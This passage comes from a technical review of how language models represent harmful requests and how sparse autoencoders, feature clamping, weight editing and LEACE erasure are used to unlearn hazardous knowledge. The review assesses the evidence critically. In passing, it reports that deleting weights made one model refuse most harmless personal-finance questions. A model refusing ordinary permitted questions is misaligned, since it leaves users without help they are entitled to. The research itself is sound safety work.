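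Nobody has a correct list of a language model's features to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on, so researchers use accuracy and sparsity as stand-ins, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) explain in *SAEBench*. In theory, an infinitely large dictionary with one active latent at a time could score perfectly on both and reveal nothing about the model, much like a phrasebook with an entry for every possible sentence. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs and scored them on eight measures. They found that improvements on the two stand-ins did not reliably lead to better results on practical tasks.

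### Why a latent need not be elementary

Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small sparse autoencoder (SAE) could have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and rebuild a blue square from two of them. As Leask and colleagues point out, a larger SAE could have nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, and would need only one to rebuild the blue square.

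Both SAEs reconstruct the activation perfectly, but their sparsity terms differ. The two separate latents are each active at strength 1, for a total of 2. A single "blue square" latent needs a strength of only √2, or about 1.41, because that is the length of the sum of the two directions. The loss is therefore lower for the compound latent, even though the model in this example has no "blue square" feature separate from its blue and square features.

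To see whether SAEs of a real model contain such compounds, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, or meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and rebuilt each direction from about four of them. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The parts also closely resembled the latents of a smaller SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations. Larger SAEs therefore seem to combine some features that smaller SAEs represent separately.

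The meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variation in the latents' directions. Some of the parts it found also look more like associations than components. The parts of a latent for the Android operating system, for example, included Californian cities. The experiment also didn't test whether GPT-2 builds its representation of Einstein from the parts the meta-SAE found.

Even so, the result makes it risky to infer a dedicated mechanism from a single latent. A latent that responds only to a hazardous topic could be a bundle of harmless features that often occur together in text. Failing to find such a latent would also prove little, because the dictionary may be incomplete. Leask and colleagues found that adding some latents from larger SAEs to a smaller one improved its accuracy, so those latents must have carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. For example, an SAE with 1,536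 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", while an SAE with 768 had nothing similar. The researchers conclude that no dictionary size yields a complete list of elementary features, although they studied only two fairly small models.

Using a larger dictionary can also cause **feature splitting**, in which one broad latent in a small SAE becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE. Leask and colleagues cite a latent for base64, a way of writing data as plain text, that split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text. Each narrower latent covers one kind of thing within the original category, unlike the meta-SAE's breakdown of Einstein into aspects. If one researcher finds ten narrow latents for a hazardous subject and another finds a single broad one, the first may simply have used a larger dictionary.

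**Feature absorption** occurs when one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". If each concept had its own latent, both would have to be active whenever a text mentioned a pig. The sparsity term is lower if the SAE learns one latent for pigs, which also encodes that they are mammals, and another for all mammals except pigs. Anyone who read only the second latent might conclude that the model doesn't represent pigs as mammals. Karvonen and colleagues describe a latent for words starting with S that could activate on 95 percent of them and miss an arbitrary 5 percent because other latents had absorbed them. A latent labelled with a dangerous subject could have similar gaps. Some SAE designs reduce absorption, notably Matryoshka SAEs, which learn several nested dictionaries at once.

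### How models represent harmful requests

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the AI company Anthropic, comes to refuse a request. They used a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce the output of the model's neurons through 30 million sparse features. This let them trace which features activate others as the model produces an answer.

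In one example, a user asks for an advertisement that recommends cleaning with two common household products together. Claude will advertise either product separately but refuses to advertise the mixture, which gives off a toxic gas. The harm comes from combining harmless parts, and the model has to recognise what the two products do together in order to refuse.

Lindsey and colleagues also examined how harm-related features connect across many prompts. Some features respond to a particular dangerous topic, mostly in ordinary text like that used early in the model's training. These help activate more general features, which respond to many kinds of harmful request, mostly in conversations between a user and an assistant. The general features then activate features for refusing. When the researchers trained dictionaries only on ordinary text, they found very few refusal features. They suggest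 that the model first learns about many separate dangers and that later training connects these to a general concept of a harmful request.

This is mostly a different kind of composition from the one the composition claim describes. The general feature is active when any one of many dangerous topics is present, whereas the claim requires several harmless features to be active together. Of the cases here, only the cleaning products clearly have harmless parts. The evidence is also selective, because Lindsey and colleagues' method satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes.

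Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, asked how much different kinds of harm have in common. They divided harmful prompts into 55 categories, such as employment scams and weapons, and trained a linear probe for each. A linear probe is a classifier that learns one direction in activation space and scores activations by how far they lie along it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, the probes were about 90 percent accurate on test data.

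They then measured how many dimensions the 55 directions really occupy. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, finds the main axes along which a set of directions lies and gives each axis a size s, with the largest first. The effective rank K is the number of axes that account for a chosen share τ of the total:

$$K = \min\left\{m : \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{m} s_k^2}{\sum_{k=1}^{55} s_k^2} \geq \tau\right\}$$

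With τ at 95 percent, K was 1 in every layer except the second to last, which means all 55 probes had learned nearly the same direction.

The way the probes were trained may largely explain why this looks like a single internal representation of harmfulness. Each probe learned to tell ten harmful prompts from ten ordinary ones, and none had to tell one kind of harm from another. Suppose we trained three probes to distinguish dogs from cars, cats from cars and horses from cars. All three could succeed by finding the direction for "animal", even if the model represented dogs, cats and horses differently. The result shows that the categories of harm share something, but it doesn't rule out separate features for each of them.

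It is also unclear whether the shared direction represents harm. On harmful prompts and school mathematics problems from other datasets, the probes' average accuracy fell to 65 percent. The weapons probe gave scores above 0.9 to the place names Halifax and Fairfield. Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. The new probes were accurate too, so the information that distinguishes harmful prompts occupies more than one direction.

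### Harm that exists only in a combination

Images allow a cleaner test of composition because researchers can change one part of the input at a time. Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026), in *Compositional Unalignment*, use an existing benchmark of 167 pairs, each made up of an image and a question that are harmful only together. In one pair, the image shows a fire, and someone who feels cold asks for the warmest spot to put their hands.

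The design has four cells. The risky image appears with the risky question, the risky image with a harmless question, a harmless image with the risky question, and a harmless image with a harmless question. If s is some measurement of the model's response, the effect of the combination itself is

$$\xi = s_{\text{both}} - s_{\text{image only}} - s_{\text{question only}} + s_{\text{neither}}$$

The subtraction removes whatever the image and the question each contribute separately. If ξ is zero, the combination adds nothing beyond its parts.

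Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles both text and images, to refuse harmful combinations, then looked for directions in the model that separate those combinations from harmless inputs. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best directions reached an AUC of up to 0.99 on pairs the researchers hadn't used to find them. Random directions averaged about 0.68, so even an arbitrary direction could partly separate the two groups.

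A score of 0.99 does not mean that the model has a separate feature for the combination. To see why, take a direction that is just the sum of "blue" and "square", and read off the value for four coloured shapes:

| | Square | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue** | 2 | 1 |
| **Red** | 1 | 0 |

Any threshold between 1 and 2 separates the blue square from the other cases, so the direction detects the combination perfectly, with an AUC of 1. But ξ is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, because the direction contains only blue and square. High detection scores are therefore compatible with both the features version of the composition claim and the dedicated-mechanism claim.

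However, the next layer could easily contain a real feature for the combination. A neuron that subtracts 1 from the sum and sets negative results to zero would give 1 for the blue square and 0 for the other three, which makes ξ equal to 1. If an engineer deleted this neuron, the model would lose a detector for blue squares but keep its features for blue and square, and other layers might still combine them. So a model can have a dedicated feature for a combination even when that combination is made of ordinary parts.

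Detection may also depend on the examples used. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) introduces another benchmark of individually harmless pictures and captions that are harmful together. Training a model on labelled examples made it much better at detecting the same sort of harm, but the improvement transferred poorly to other collections of harmful material. A direction found on half of 167 pairs could also transfer poorly.

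In all these cases, the harm comes from a combination in the input, which is different from a harmful skill made up of harmless features inside the model. Someone could find every dangerous pairing of pictures and questions without learning whether, for example, the knowledge needed to make a weapon has its own features.

### A mechanism for producing harmful answers

The best evidence that a model has a part dedicated to harmful answers is the weight-deletion experiment in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. The researchers estimated how much each weight contributes to harmful answers and to ordinary tasks, then deleted the weights that mattered only for harmful answers. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion weights.

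The researchers deleted 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 of the Llama model's 8 billion. Deleting the same number of similar-sized weights at random had almost no effect. When the researchers deleted weights chosen using only one type of harm, such as malicious software, the model also produced less hate speech and fewer instructions for physical harm. The weights for different harms overlapped considerably with each other but hardly at all with the weights for answering trivia questions.

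Much of this separation seems to come from safety training. The researchers measured how far they could reduce harmful answers without lowering trivia accuracy by more than five percentage points, in tests where the model's answer already began by complying. The reduction was 92 percent in the Llama model with safety training, but only 48 percent in the version without it. They also tested successive stages of OLMo-3-7B, which its developers publish, with the model's refusals disabled and an accuracy loss of up to ten points allowed. The reduction was 39 percent after the model had learned to follow instructions and 94 percent after it had learned to prefer safe responses to unsafe ones. These comparisons don't completely isolate the effect of safety training, since each later stage also involved more training overall. Separation was already easy in the two Qwen models without the final training,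 but those models also already refused many harmful requests.

If safety training concentrates the production of harmful answers into few weights, the claim that this behaviour has a dedicated mechanism may hold for the finished chatbot but be much less true of the model it was trained from. The researchers also found that separation varied with size among Qwen models, with no useful separation at 1.5 billion weights and the clearest at 14 and 32 billion.

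The deletions also had side effects. Most general test scores changed little, but the models became worse at following instructions, partly because they refused too often. The most striking loss, which did not show up in the standard tests, was on harmless questions about personal finance. The Llama model refused 2 percent of these before the deletion and 70 percent afterwards. The two Qwen models still answered most of them, but often apologised first. The researchers attribute this to ordinary financial advice being close to topics the models have learned to refuse, such as insider trading.

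The researchers do not claim to have found the whole mechanism. The models produce few harmful answers without the deleted weights, but a model that keeps only those weights can't produce coherent text. To write a harmful answer, a model also needs the grammar, facts and planning it uses for everything else.

### Recognising harm, producing it and knowing how

A model can recognise a harmful task, be willing to do it when asked, and know how to do it, and any of these can be true without the others. Yet the word "harmfulness" in these papers can refer to any of the three.

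Lindsey et al., Shah et al. and Lee et al. mainly studied recognition of harm, which can exist without much influence on behaviour. When Shah et al. removed all 55 directions, the share of safe answers rose only from 89 to 91 percent. Subtracting a larger multiple of the main shared direction worked far better, but such a large change may affect much more than the model's recognition of harm. Lee et al. likewise found that deleting several of the directions that best detected a harmful combination hardly affected whether the model refused.

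In the weight-deletion study, models could lose most of their ability to produce harmful content and still recognise harmful requests. Whether recognition can also be removed depends on the model. In the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, the researchers could delete weights for recognising harm and leave other abilities largely intact. In Llama, they found no weights whose deletion affected recognition alone; accuracy on trivia and the coherence of the model's writing fell too.

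Even within production, refusing and writing a harmful answer seem to be laid out differently in the network. Ganguli and Moraffah describe the small gate of neurons late in the network, which controls whether the model complies or refuses, as relying on early layers to detect whether a prompt is harmful. The weight-deletion study also found a compact part for refusal, five to seven adjacent layers, but nearer the middle of the network. However, deleting the weights for harmful answers from any single quarter of the layers did not have the full effect of deleting them all. A small gate may therefore control whether the model answers, while the ability to write the answer is spread more widely.

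A model's knowledge of how to cause harm matters most for unlearning, but these studies provide the least evidence about it. The only direct comparison is a control experiment in the weight-deletion study, where the researchers used the same method to delete weights for answering trivia questions. In all three models, the ability to produce harmful answers fell roughly in step with accuracy on trivia. Factual knowledge in general was thus much harder to isolate than the production of harmful answers.

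This is only weak evidence for the weights version of the composition claim. The trivia questions covered many subjects, so the experiment couldn't show whether knowledge of one narrow field has its own weights. A method that fails to isolate all of a model's general knowledge might still isolate its knowledge of a narrow subject, such as medieval coins.

### Why reading activations can't identify the basic units

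An activation is a list of numbers, and many sets of directions can add up to the same list. For example, the activation for a blue square can be described as a "blue" direction plus a "square" direction, or as a single "blue square" direction. Training a sparse autoencoder favors whichever description has the lower loss, which depends on the penalty and dictionary size the researchers chose. The result doesn't show whether later layers use blue and square separately or only as a pair.

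If a model's later layers use its representation of "blue" in many computations, deleting that representation will affect them all, however a sparse autoencoder (SAE) labels it. Researchers can find out how widely a candidate part is used only by changing it, for instance by switching off SAE features, and observing what else changes.

Lindsey and colleagues ran such a test on a harmless example. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. The active features suggested that the model first moved from Dallas to Texas, then combined Texas with the idea of a capital. To check this, the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, and the model answered Sacramento. The model could therefore use "Texas" and "capital" independently, since one could change while the other kept its role.

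The arrangement of a model's features can partly predict which combinations of concepts it will handle reliably. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the angles between the directions for separate concepts and used them to predict a model's mistakes on tasks that combine those concepts, without testing the combinations first. In one task, the model had to recall facts in different languages, such as the capital of Spain in Spanish. Models combined concepts reliably when their directions were nearly at right angles and made more mistakes when the directions were closer together.

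If the same is true of dangerous capabilities, the parts that combine most easily would be those that a model stores most separately. An engineer might be able to remove one of them cleanly, but the model would still lose everything else that part is used for. The angles only predict whether a combination is likely to work, and can't show that a model uses it to produce a particular answer.

Even a successful intervention may reveal only one of several routes. In the Dallas example, Claude also had a shortcut alongside the two-step route through Texas. Similarly, a model could store a dangerous procedure as a whole and also be able to assemble it from general knowledge. The dedicated-mechanism claim and the composition claim would then both be partly right, and the model could still reconstruct the procedure after an engineer removed the stored version.

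## Experiments that suppress selected features

Switching a feature off is the most direct way to find out what depends on it. If a dangerous capability consists of ordinary features, suppressing them should weaken both that capability and some harmless ones. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) ran the experiment that later work builds on. They tried to make two small Google models, Gemma 2B and the newer Gemma 2 2B, fail the biology questions in WMDP, a benchmark used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge.

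A model can get a multiple-choice question right by luck, so Farrell and colleagues kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the four options. That left 172 of the 1,273 questions for Gemma 2B and 522 for Gemma 2 2B. Each model therefore started with a perfect score on its own set.

### Choosing features and clamping them

The researchers ran a forget set of biology papers related to bioweapons and a retain set of Wikipedia articles through each model. They measured how often each feature in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fired on each set. They discarded features that fired too often on the retain set, for example on more than 1 percent of tokens. From the rest, they targeted the features that fired most often on the forget set.

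They then clamped these features. Whenever a target feature was active, they replaced its strength f with a fixed negative number, −c, and they left it alone when it was inactive. If d is the feature's direction, clamping changes the activation x to

$$x' = x - (f + c)\,d$$

This removes the feature's contribution when c is zero. A larger c also pushes the activation in the opposite direction, to a point that normal text would rarely produce, because an SAE never gives a feature a negative strength.

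### A feature for natural selection

Feature 9163 in Gemma 2B fired on text about evolution, natural selection, mutation and adaptation. It fired on both ordinary web pages and the papers in the forget set, but peaked at 2.6 on the web pages and 10.9 on the papers. Farrell and colleagues tested it on a question about why it matters that captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living close to people. The correct answer is that human activity exerts selective pressure.

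With the feature set to zero, the model still gave the right answer a probability above 99 percent. Clamping the feature to −5 changed very little. Between −10 and −15 the probability began to fall, and by about −20 the model gave a wrong answer a probability above 99 percent. Its scores on unrelated subjects didn't drop until the clamp went past −30. The clamp worked for 19 of the 24 orders of the answer options. Clamping other features that were active on the same question either left the right answer in place or caused large side effects, unless the feature was also about biology.

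The result at zero suggests that the natural-selection direction could influence the model's answer on the hazardous-knowledge test, but that the model did not need it to answer correctly. This is weaker than the dependence on a harmless feature that would support the features version of the composition claim. Karvonen and colleagues explain that setting features to zero is a strict test of whether a concept sits in them, because it removes the concept only if the researchers have found all the features that represent it. Pushing a few features hard can change a model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many.

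### Many features at once

Clamping 10 to 20 features in Gemma 2 2B made the model fail a large share of its 522 questions. Clamping caused about as much forgetting as RMU, the fine-tuning method that scrambles activations on hazardous text, but it lowered scores more on unrelated exam questions. The clamped model did seem to predict ordinary web text slightly better than the RMU models. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAEs or the way of intervening on them would have to improve considerably before the approach could compete.

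The researchers also ran a control experiment to test why clamping works. The original features might only detect biology, and any large push after that would degrade the answer. The control kept these features as triggers but pushed along the directions of randomly chosen features.

When random directions replaced the real ones in Gemma 2 2B, forgetting became much weaker and the damage to ordinary text grew, so the specific directions mattered. In Gemma 2B, which produced the natural-selection result, random directions worked just as well as the real ones. This control used a whole set of features, not feature 9163 alone, but it leaves open the possibility that the content of the features mattered less in that model than the timing of the disturbance.

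Strong suppression can also damage a capability without giving much evidence that it shares the suppressed feature. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, suppressed a single feature for cyber threats in Gemma 2 2B. Accuracy fell from 37.6 to 29.9 percent on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, but from 43.8 percent to zero on school mathematics problems. Arithmetic is unlikely to depend on a feature for cyber threats. More probably, the suppression was so strong that the later layers could no longer work properly.

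### Clamping only in some contexts

In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues responded to Farrell and colleagues with a more selective procedure. They chose features by comparing the forget set with harmless biology text instead of Wikipedia, to exclude features common to all biology. They also noticed that most features are rarely at exactly zero, so a clamp that responds to any activity is triggered too often. They therefore intervened only when a feature's activation exceeded a small threshold.

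One version, Clamp Prime, directly suppresses five selected features. The other, Refusal Clamp, uses ten selected features only as triggers. If any of them passes the threshold, it clamps a different feature, which an automatic labelling tool had associated with refusals. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The harmless questions come from history, geography, human ageing and computer science.

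| Method | WMDP biology | Harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 58.6 | 57.1 |
| RMU | 31.5 | 58.3 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9 | 55.2 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2 | 53.5 |

Khoriaty and colleagues report that their approach kept more harmless knowledge than the original clamping did, but less than RMU. Counting only accuracy above the 25 percent expected from guessing, Clamp Prime preserved 93 percent of the harmless knowledge, Refusal Clamp 88 percent, and RMU all of it. Refusal Clamp had the highest combined score on the researchers' measure because it caused the most forgetting.

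Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, went further and made the decision for a whole text at once. Their guardrail calculates the share of tokens on which at least one selected feature is active:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{some selected feature is active at token } t\big]$$

T is the number of tokens in the text x. If ρ is higher than it is for 95 percent of retain texts, the guardrail clamps the selected features throughout the text; otherwise it changes nothing. In a comparison on Gemma 2 2B, each method had to keep at least 99 percent of the model's accuracy on unrelated questions. Under that constraint, the guardrail cut WMDP biology accuracy to 29.6 percent, compared with 50.0 percent for RMU and 59.2 percent for the original clamping.

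The 29.6 percent here and the 29.9 percent for Clamp Prime are not directly comparable because they come from different sets of questions. Khoriaty and colleagues tested all 1,273 questions, on which their model started at 58.6 percent. Muhamed and colleagues tested only the 522 that their model answered correctly in every ordering of the answer choices, so it started at 100 percent. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns against pooling the two kinds of figure for this reason.

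These conditional methods resemble the earlier check for purple, which left red and blue intact on their own. They show that a developer can suppress answers on a subject while keeping the underlying features usable in other contexts. However, their triggers respond to any one of several related features, or to how often such features appear. These triggers can detect that a text is about viruses and disease, but they cannot distinguish a harmful combination of virology and something else from virology alone.

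All these interventions act while the model is running and leave its weights unchanged. Farrell and colleagues state that the weights still contain the original knowledge. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without the SAE.

### Writing the edit into the weights

Several groups have since used SAE features to guide permanent changes. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, edited the weights directly with a method called PISCES. Each neuron in the layers they targeted adds its own fixed vector v to the activation, scaled by how active the neuron is:

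$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

PISCES breaks these vectors into SAE features, sets the features for the unwanted concept to negative values, and puts the rebuilt vectors back into the model. It finds those features by looking at which words each one makes more or less likely, then checking them by hand.

The researchers erased eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, golf and uranium, one at a time. In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy on the erased concept fell to 14 percent of its original level, while accuracy on similar subjects stayed at 84 percent. RMU did worse on both measures, at 22 and 77 percent. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods performed nearly the same.

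PISCES worked best on concepts for which the SAE had clear, specific features, such as golf, baseball and the Republic of Ireland, and worse on uranium, for which it lacked such features. The model may have dedicated mechanisms for some subjects but not others, in which case the dedicated-mechanism claim would be right about the first group and the composition claim about the second. But eleven concepts are too few to establish this, and the SAE may have missed uranium features that the model does have.

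Changing the weights also did not guarantee removal. Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained the edited models further on text about the erased concept, leaving out anything that contained the test answers. Accuracy returned to 52 percent of its original level in Gemma and 65 percent in Llama. It recovered less than it did after RMU (79 and 93 percent), but much of the knowledge must have survived the edit.

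Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, instead fine-tuned the model itself to suppress the selected features. Training reduces those features' activity on virology texts and keeps the model's activations steady on general biology, so the model can learn not to use a feature in one context but still use it in another. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on WMDP biology fell from 68.3 to 30.9 percent, close to guessing, while accuracy on school and college biology fell only from 76.8 to 74.1 percent. RMU left the two scores at 34.5 and 67.8 percent. Ashuach and colleagues do not guarantee that the knowledge is gone, and note that traces may remain across the model.

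The method from Wang, Li and colleagues uses SAE features to select the directions in which weights may change, and penalises changes in other directions. It reduced cybersecurity accuracy in Gemma 2 2B to 23.9 percent, about the level of guessing, while mathematics accuracy fell only from 43.8 to 42.1 percent. Clamping one cyber-threat feature in the same model had wiped out its mathematics performance. How entangled two subjects appear can therefore depend on the method of intervention.

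### How much depends on the dictionary

The size of the dictionary matters too. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (November 2026), Hatua, Cano and Subudhi trained SAEs with about 4,000 to 64,000 entries on every layer of four small models. They first taught the models facts about fictitious authors from the TOFU benchmark, then tried to suppress one author at a time. They turned down the features that were more active for that author than for the others, and turned down those with the largest difference the most.

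Their measure of success is selectivity, the damage to the target author divided by the damage to the authors the model should remember:

$$S = \frac{\Delta_{\text{forget}} + \epsilon}{\Delta_{\text{retain}} + \epsilon}$$

Each Δ is the increase in the model's prediction error, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A selectivity of 1 means the intervention increases both errors equally.

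They also measured overlap, the number of features active for both the target author and the others divided by the number active for either. An overlap of 1 means the two share every feature. The table gives each figure for the smallest and the largest dictionary. The first overlap column covers the 2,048 features that best distinguish the target author, and the second covers all features in use.

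| Model | Selectivity | Overlap, top 2,048 | Overlap, all in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.34 → 2.03 | 0.885 → 0.995 | 0.960 → 0.964 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.55 → 3.48 | 0.972 → 0.455 | 0.902 → 0.805 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.08 → 5.52 | 0.899 → 0.468 | 0.902 → 0.801 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.08 → 6.06 | 0.909 → 0.739 | 0.944 → 0.331 |

Much of the apparent sharing of features between authors must have come from the SAE's dictionary, because the smallest and largest dictionaries gave very different results while GPT-2 Large stayed the same. With the smallest dictionary, almost all the relevant features were shared, and suppressing them hurt the model's performance on every author about equally. A researcher who saw only those results could naturally have concluded that the model stores its knowledge of different authors in common parts.

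In GPT-2 Small, the sharing may come from the model itself rather than from the dictionary. Overlap stayed close to complete at every dictionary size, and selectivity fell slightly as the dictionary grew. Too few entries is an unlikely explanation, since the largest dictionary had 85 entries for every number in the activation, a higher ratio than any other model's. Hatua and colleagues suggest that a larger dictionary helps only if the model has separable structure to find.

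Low overlap doesn't prove that the model has separate parts, though. As in the earlier example of colours and shapes, an SAE with spare entries may learn one entry for "blue square" even if the model has only "blue" and "square". That entry is inactive for blue circles and red squares, so suppressing it affects only blue squares. Selectivity would rise and overlap would fall, even though the model's features were as widely shared as before. A small dictionary can have the opposite effect and make separate features look shared.

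The number of entries an SAE uses at a time can greatly affect how many features it recovers, even on artificial data whose features are known. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* describes an experiment in which Chen and colleagues built data from 128 known features and trained SAEs with 8,192 entries on it. An SAE that used 20 entries at a time recovered 98 percent of the features by a strict standard, while one that used 30 recovered 24 percent.

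The selectivity scores also need careful interpretation. For the GPT-2 models, the researchers reduced the weight on sparsity as the dictionary grew, to a sixteenth of its starting value, so dictionary size was not the only thing that changed. In Llama, overlap among the top features rose between the 4K and 16K dictionaries as selectivity rose, so overlap can't be the whole explanation. Damage also grew as the selectivity ratio improved. From the smallest dictionary to the largest, the increase in Llama's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose from 8 to 133 for the target author and from 3 to 24 for the authors it was supposed to remember.

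Invented authors are also an easy case because the models learned about them only from the added training, and few other facts depend on details such as a fictitious novelist's birthplace. Knowledge of biology has far more connections to other knowledge, so the same dictionary might separate it less well.

### Ordinary science in the test material

The question about bats is ordinary ecology, so it is unsurprising that a feature for natural selection contributes to the answer. It would do so even if the model had a dedicated mechanism for weapons knowledge that the question never touched. The same problem affects most of the evidence from WMDP, because its questions stop short of truly hazardous knowledge and its biology forget set consists of published research papers. Researchers who test a model's knowledge of ordinary science will find ordinary features whichever claim is right.

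The features in these studies are mostly ordinary. Khoriaty and colleagues clamped five features, which were labelled as concerning the coronavirus pandemic, viral RNA, viral infections, the spread of disease, and respiratory conditions and treatments. Ashuach and colleagues describe their target features as capturing harmful biosecurity concepts, but the list includes shingles, yellow fever, the immune response and vaccination. One Gemma feature was labelled as concerning flowers, although it also fired on text about how viruses replicate.

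The selection method makes such a result more likely. It ranks features highly if they fire often in virology papers and rarely elsewhere, as features for basic virology vocabulary would. A feature for something dangerous would probably fire rarely even in these papers, and an SAE trained on general web text might not have one. *BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026), a small study of refusals, found that many features that a statistical test had linked to biological hazards encoded generic technical and policy vocabulary.

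The natural-selection feature therefore does not show that dangerous knowledge is made of harmless features. CRISP's clean results do not show that such knowledge has features of its own either, because CRISP separated virology from the rest of biology, and both subjects are mostly harmless.

Some of the questions may not test knowledge of biology. Farrell and colleagues found that the longest option was correct in 42 percent of the WMDP biology questions. Of the 172 questions that Gemma 2B always answered correctly, it answered 39 correctly from the options alone, whatever their order. An intervention that makes the model fail one of these may have disrupted its ability to guess from the options without affecting its knowledge of biology.

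If the composition claim is right, suppression should mainly damage harmless knowledge close to the target, and most of these experiments did not measure that damage. Farrell, Khoriaty, Muhamed and their colleagues checked for side effects mainly with questions on history, geography, computer science and human ageing. Ashuach and colleagues tested general biology and all of MMLU, but virology is only one of MMLU's 57 subjects, so a lower virology score would barely change the average. A model could lose most of its knowledge about vaccines and still do well on all of these tests.

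## Erasing a concept from internal representations and from image generators

The results of suppressing features depend on how a sparse autoencoder divides up a model's activations. Concept erasure avoids this problem by starting from examples labelled by whether they involve a concept. An engineer then changes the model's activations or weights so that nobody can read the concept out of them or get the model to generate it. One kind of erasure comes with a mathematical guarantee, so we can calculate exactly what removing a combination does to its parts.

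### What linear erasure guarantees

A linear predictor reads an activation along a single direction, as the linear probes for harmful prompts did. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out when such a predictor can learn nothing about a concept. Let X be the activation, and let Z be 1 for examples that involve the concept and 0 for the rest. They proved that no linear predictor of Z can beat a constant guess if, and only if, the average activation is the same in both groups:

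$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = 1] = \mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = 0]$$

Beating a constant guess means having a lower average error on some convex loss. Convex losses include the error measures normally used to train classifiers. The condition is equivalent to zero covariance between Z and every number in the activation. Covariance measures how much two quantities tend to rise and fall together.

The LEACE method edits each activation x to meet this condition:

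$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

The method applies the formula from right to left. It first subtracts the average activation from x, and W rescales the result so that it varies equally in every direction. P keeps only the part that covaries with the concept, W⁺ undoes the rescaling, and the method subtracts the result from x. Among edits that multiply an activation by a matrix and add a constant, this one meets the condition with the smallest average squared change. For a yes-or-no concept, it removes only one direction.

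The guarantee holds only for linear predictors on the data used to fit the eraser. A nonlinear predictor may still recover the concept, and Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical edit could prevent this for every nonlinear predictor without destroying other information.

### Erasing blue squares

The earlier example of colours and shapes shows what this means for a combination. Let a be 1 for a blue object and 0 for a red one, and let b be 1 for a square and 0 for a circle. Suppose a and b are independent fair coin flips and the model stores them as the vector (a, b). The target is z = ab, which is 1 only for blue squares.

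The covariance between z and each part is

$$\text{Cov}(a, z) = \mathbb{E}[az] - \mathbb{E}[a]\,\mathbb{E}[z] = \tfrac{1}{4} - \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{1}{8}$$

and the same for b. Since a and b vary equally and independently, LEACE deletes the direction (1, 1), which leaves only the difference a − b.

| Object | Before erasure | After erasure | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | (1, 1) | (½, ½) | 0 |
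| Blue circle | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Red square | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | −1 |
| Red circle | (0, 0) | (½, ½) | 0 |

Blue squares are now at (½, ½), and so is the average of the other three objects, so the guarantee holds. But the harmless parts have suffered. The share of the variation in a that a linear predictor can recover from a − b is

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(a,\, a-b)^2}{\text{Var}(a)\,\text{Var}(a-b)} = \frac{(1/4)^2}{(1/4)(1/2)} = \frac{1}{2}$$

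It was 1 before the erasure. The same is true of b, so "blue" and "square" have each lost half of their linearly readable variance.

Some information about the combination also remains. An object with a nonzero a − b is never a blue square, while an object with a − b equal to zero is a blue square half the time, up from one in four when a − b is unknown. This isn't enough to beat always guessing "not a blue square", which is right 75 percent of the time. Anyone who already knows that the object is blue can do much better, because 0 then means a square and 1 means a circle.

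This example is illustrative and was not measured in any model. It assumes that the two parts are independent, equally common and stored without noise, and that the model has no separate feature for the combination. If the model did have one and stored (a, b, ab), an engineer could delete the third number and leave "blue" and "square" untouched. However, a linear predictor could still recover two-thirds of the variation in z from the first two numbers. LEACE has to remove that information as well, which leaves "blue" and "square" with only two-thirds of their readable variance. Damage to the parts therefore does not prove that the combination lacks its own feature. In this version, the four kinds of object also remain at four different points, so a nonlinear predictor could still identify every blue square.

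### Concepts that go together with useful information

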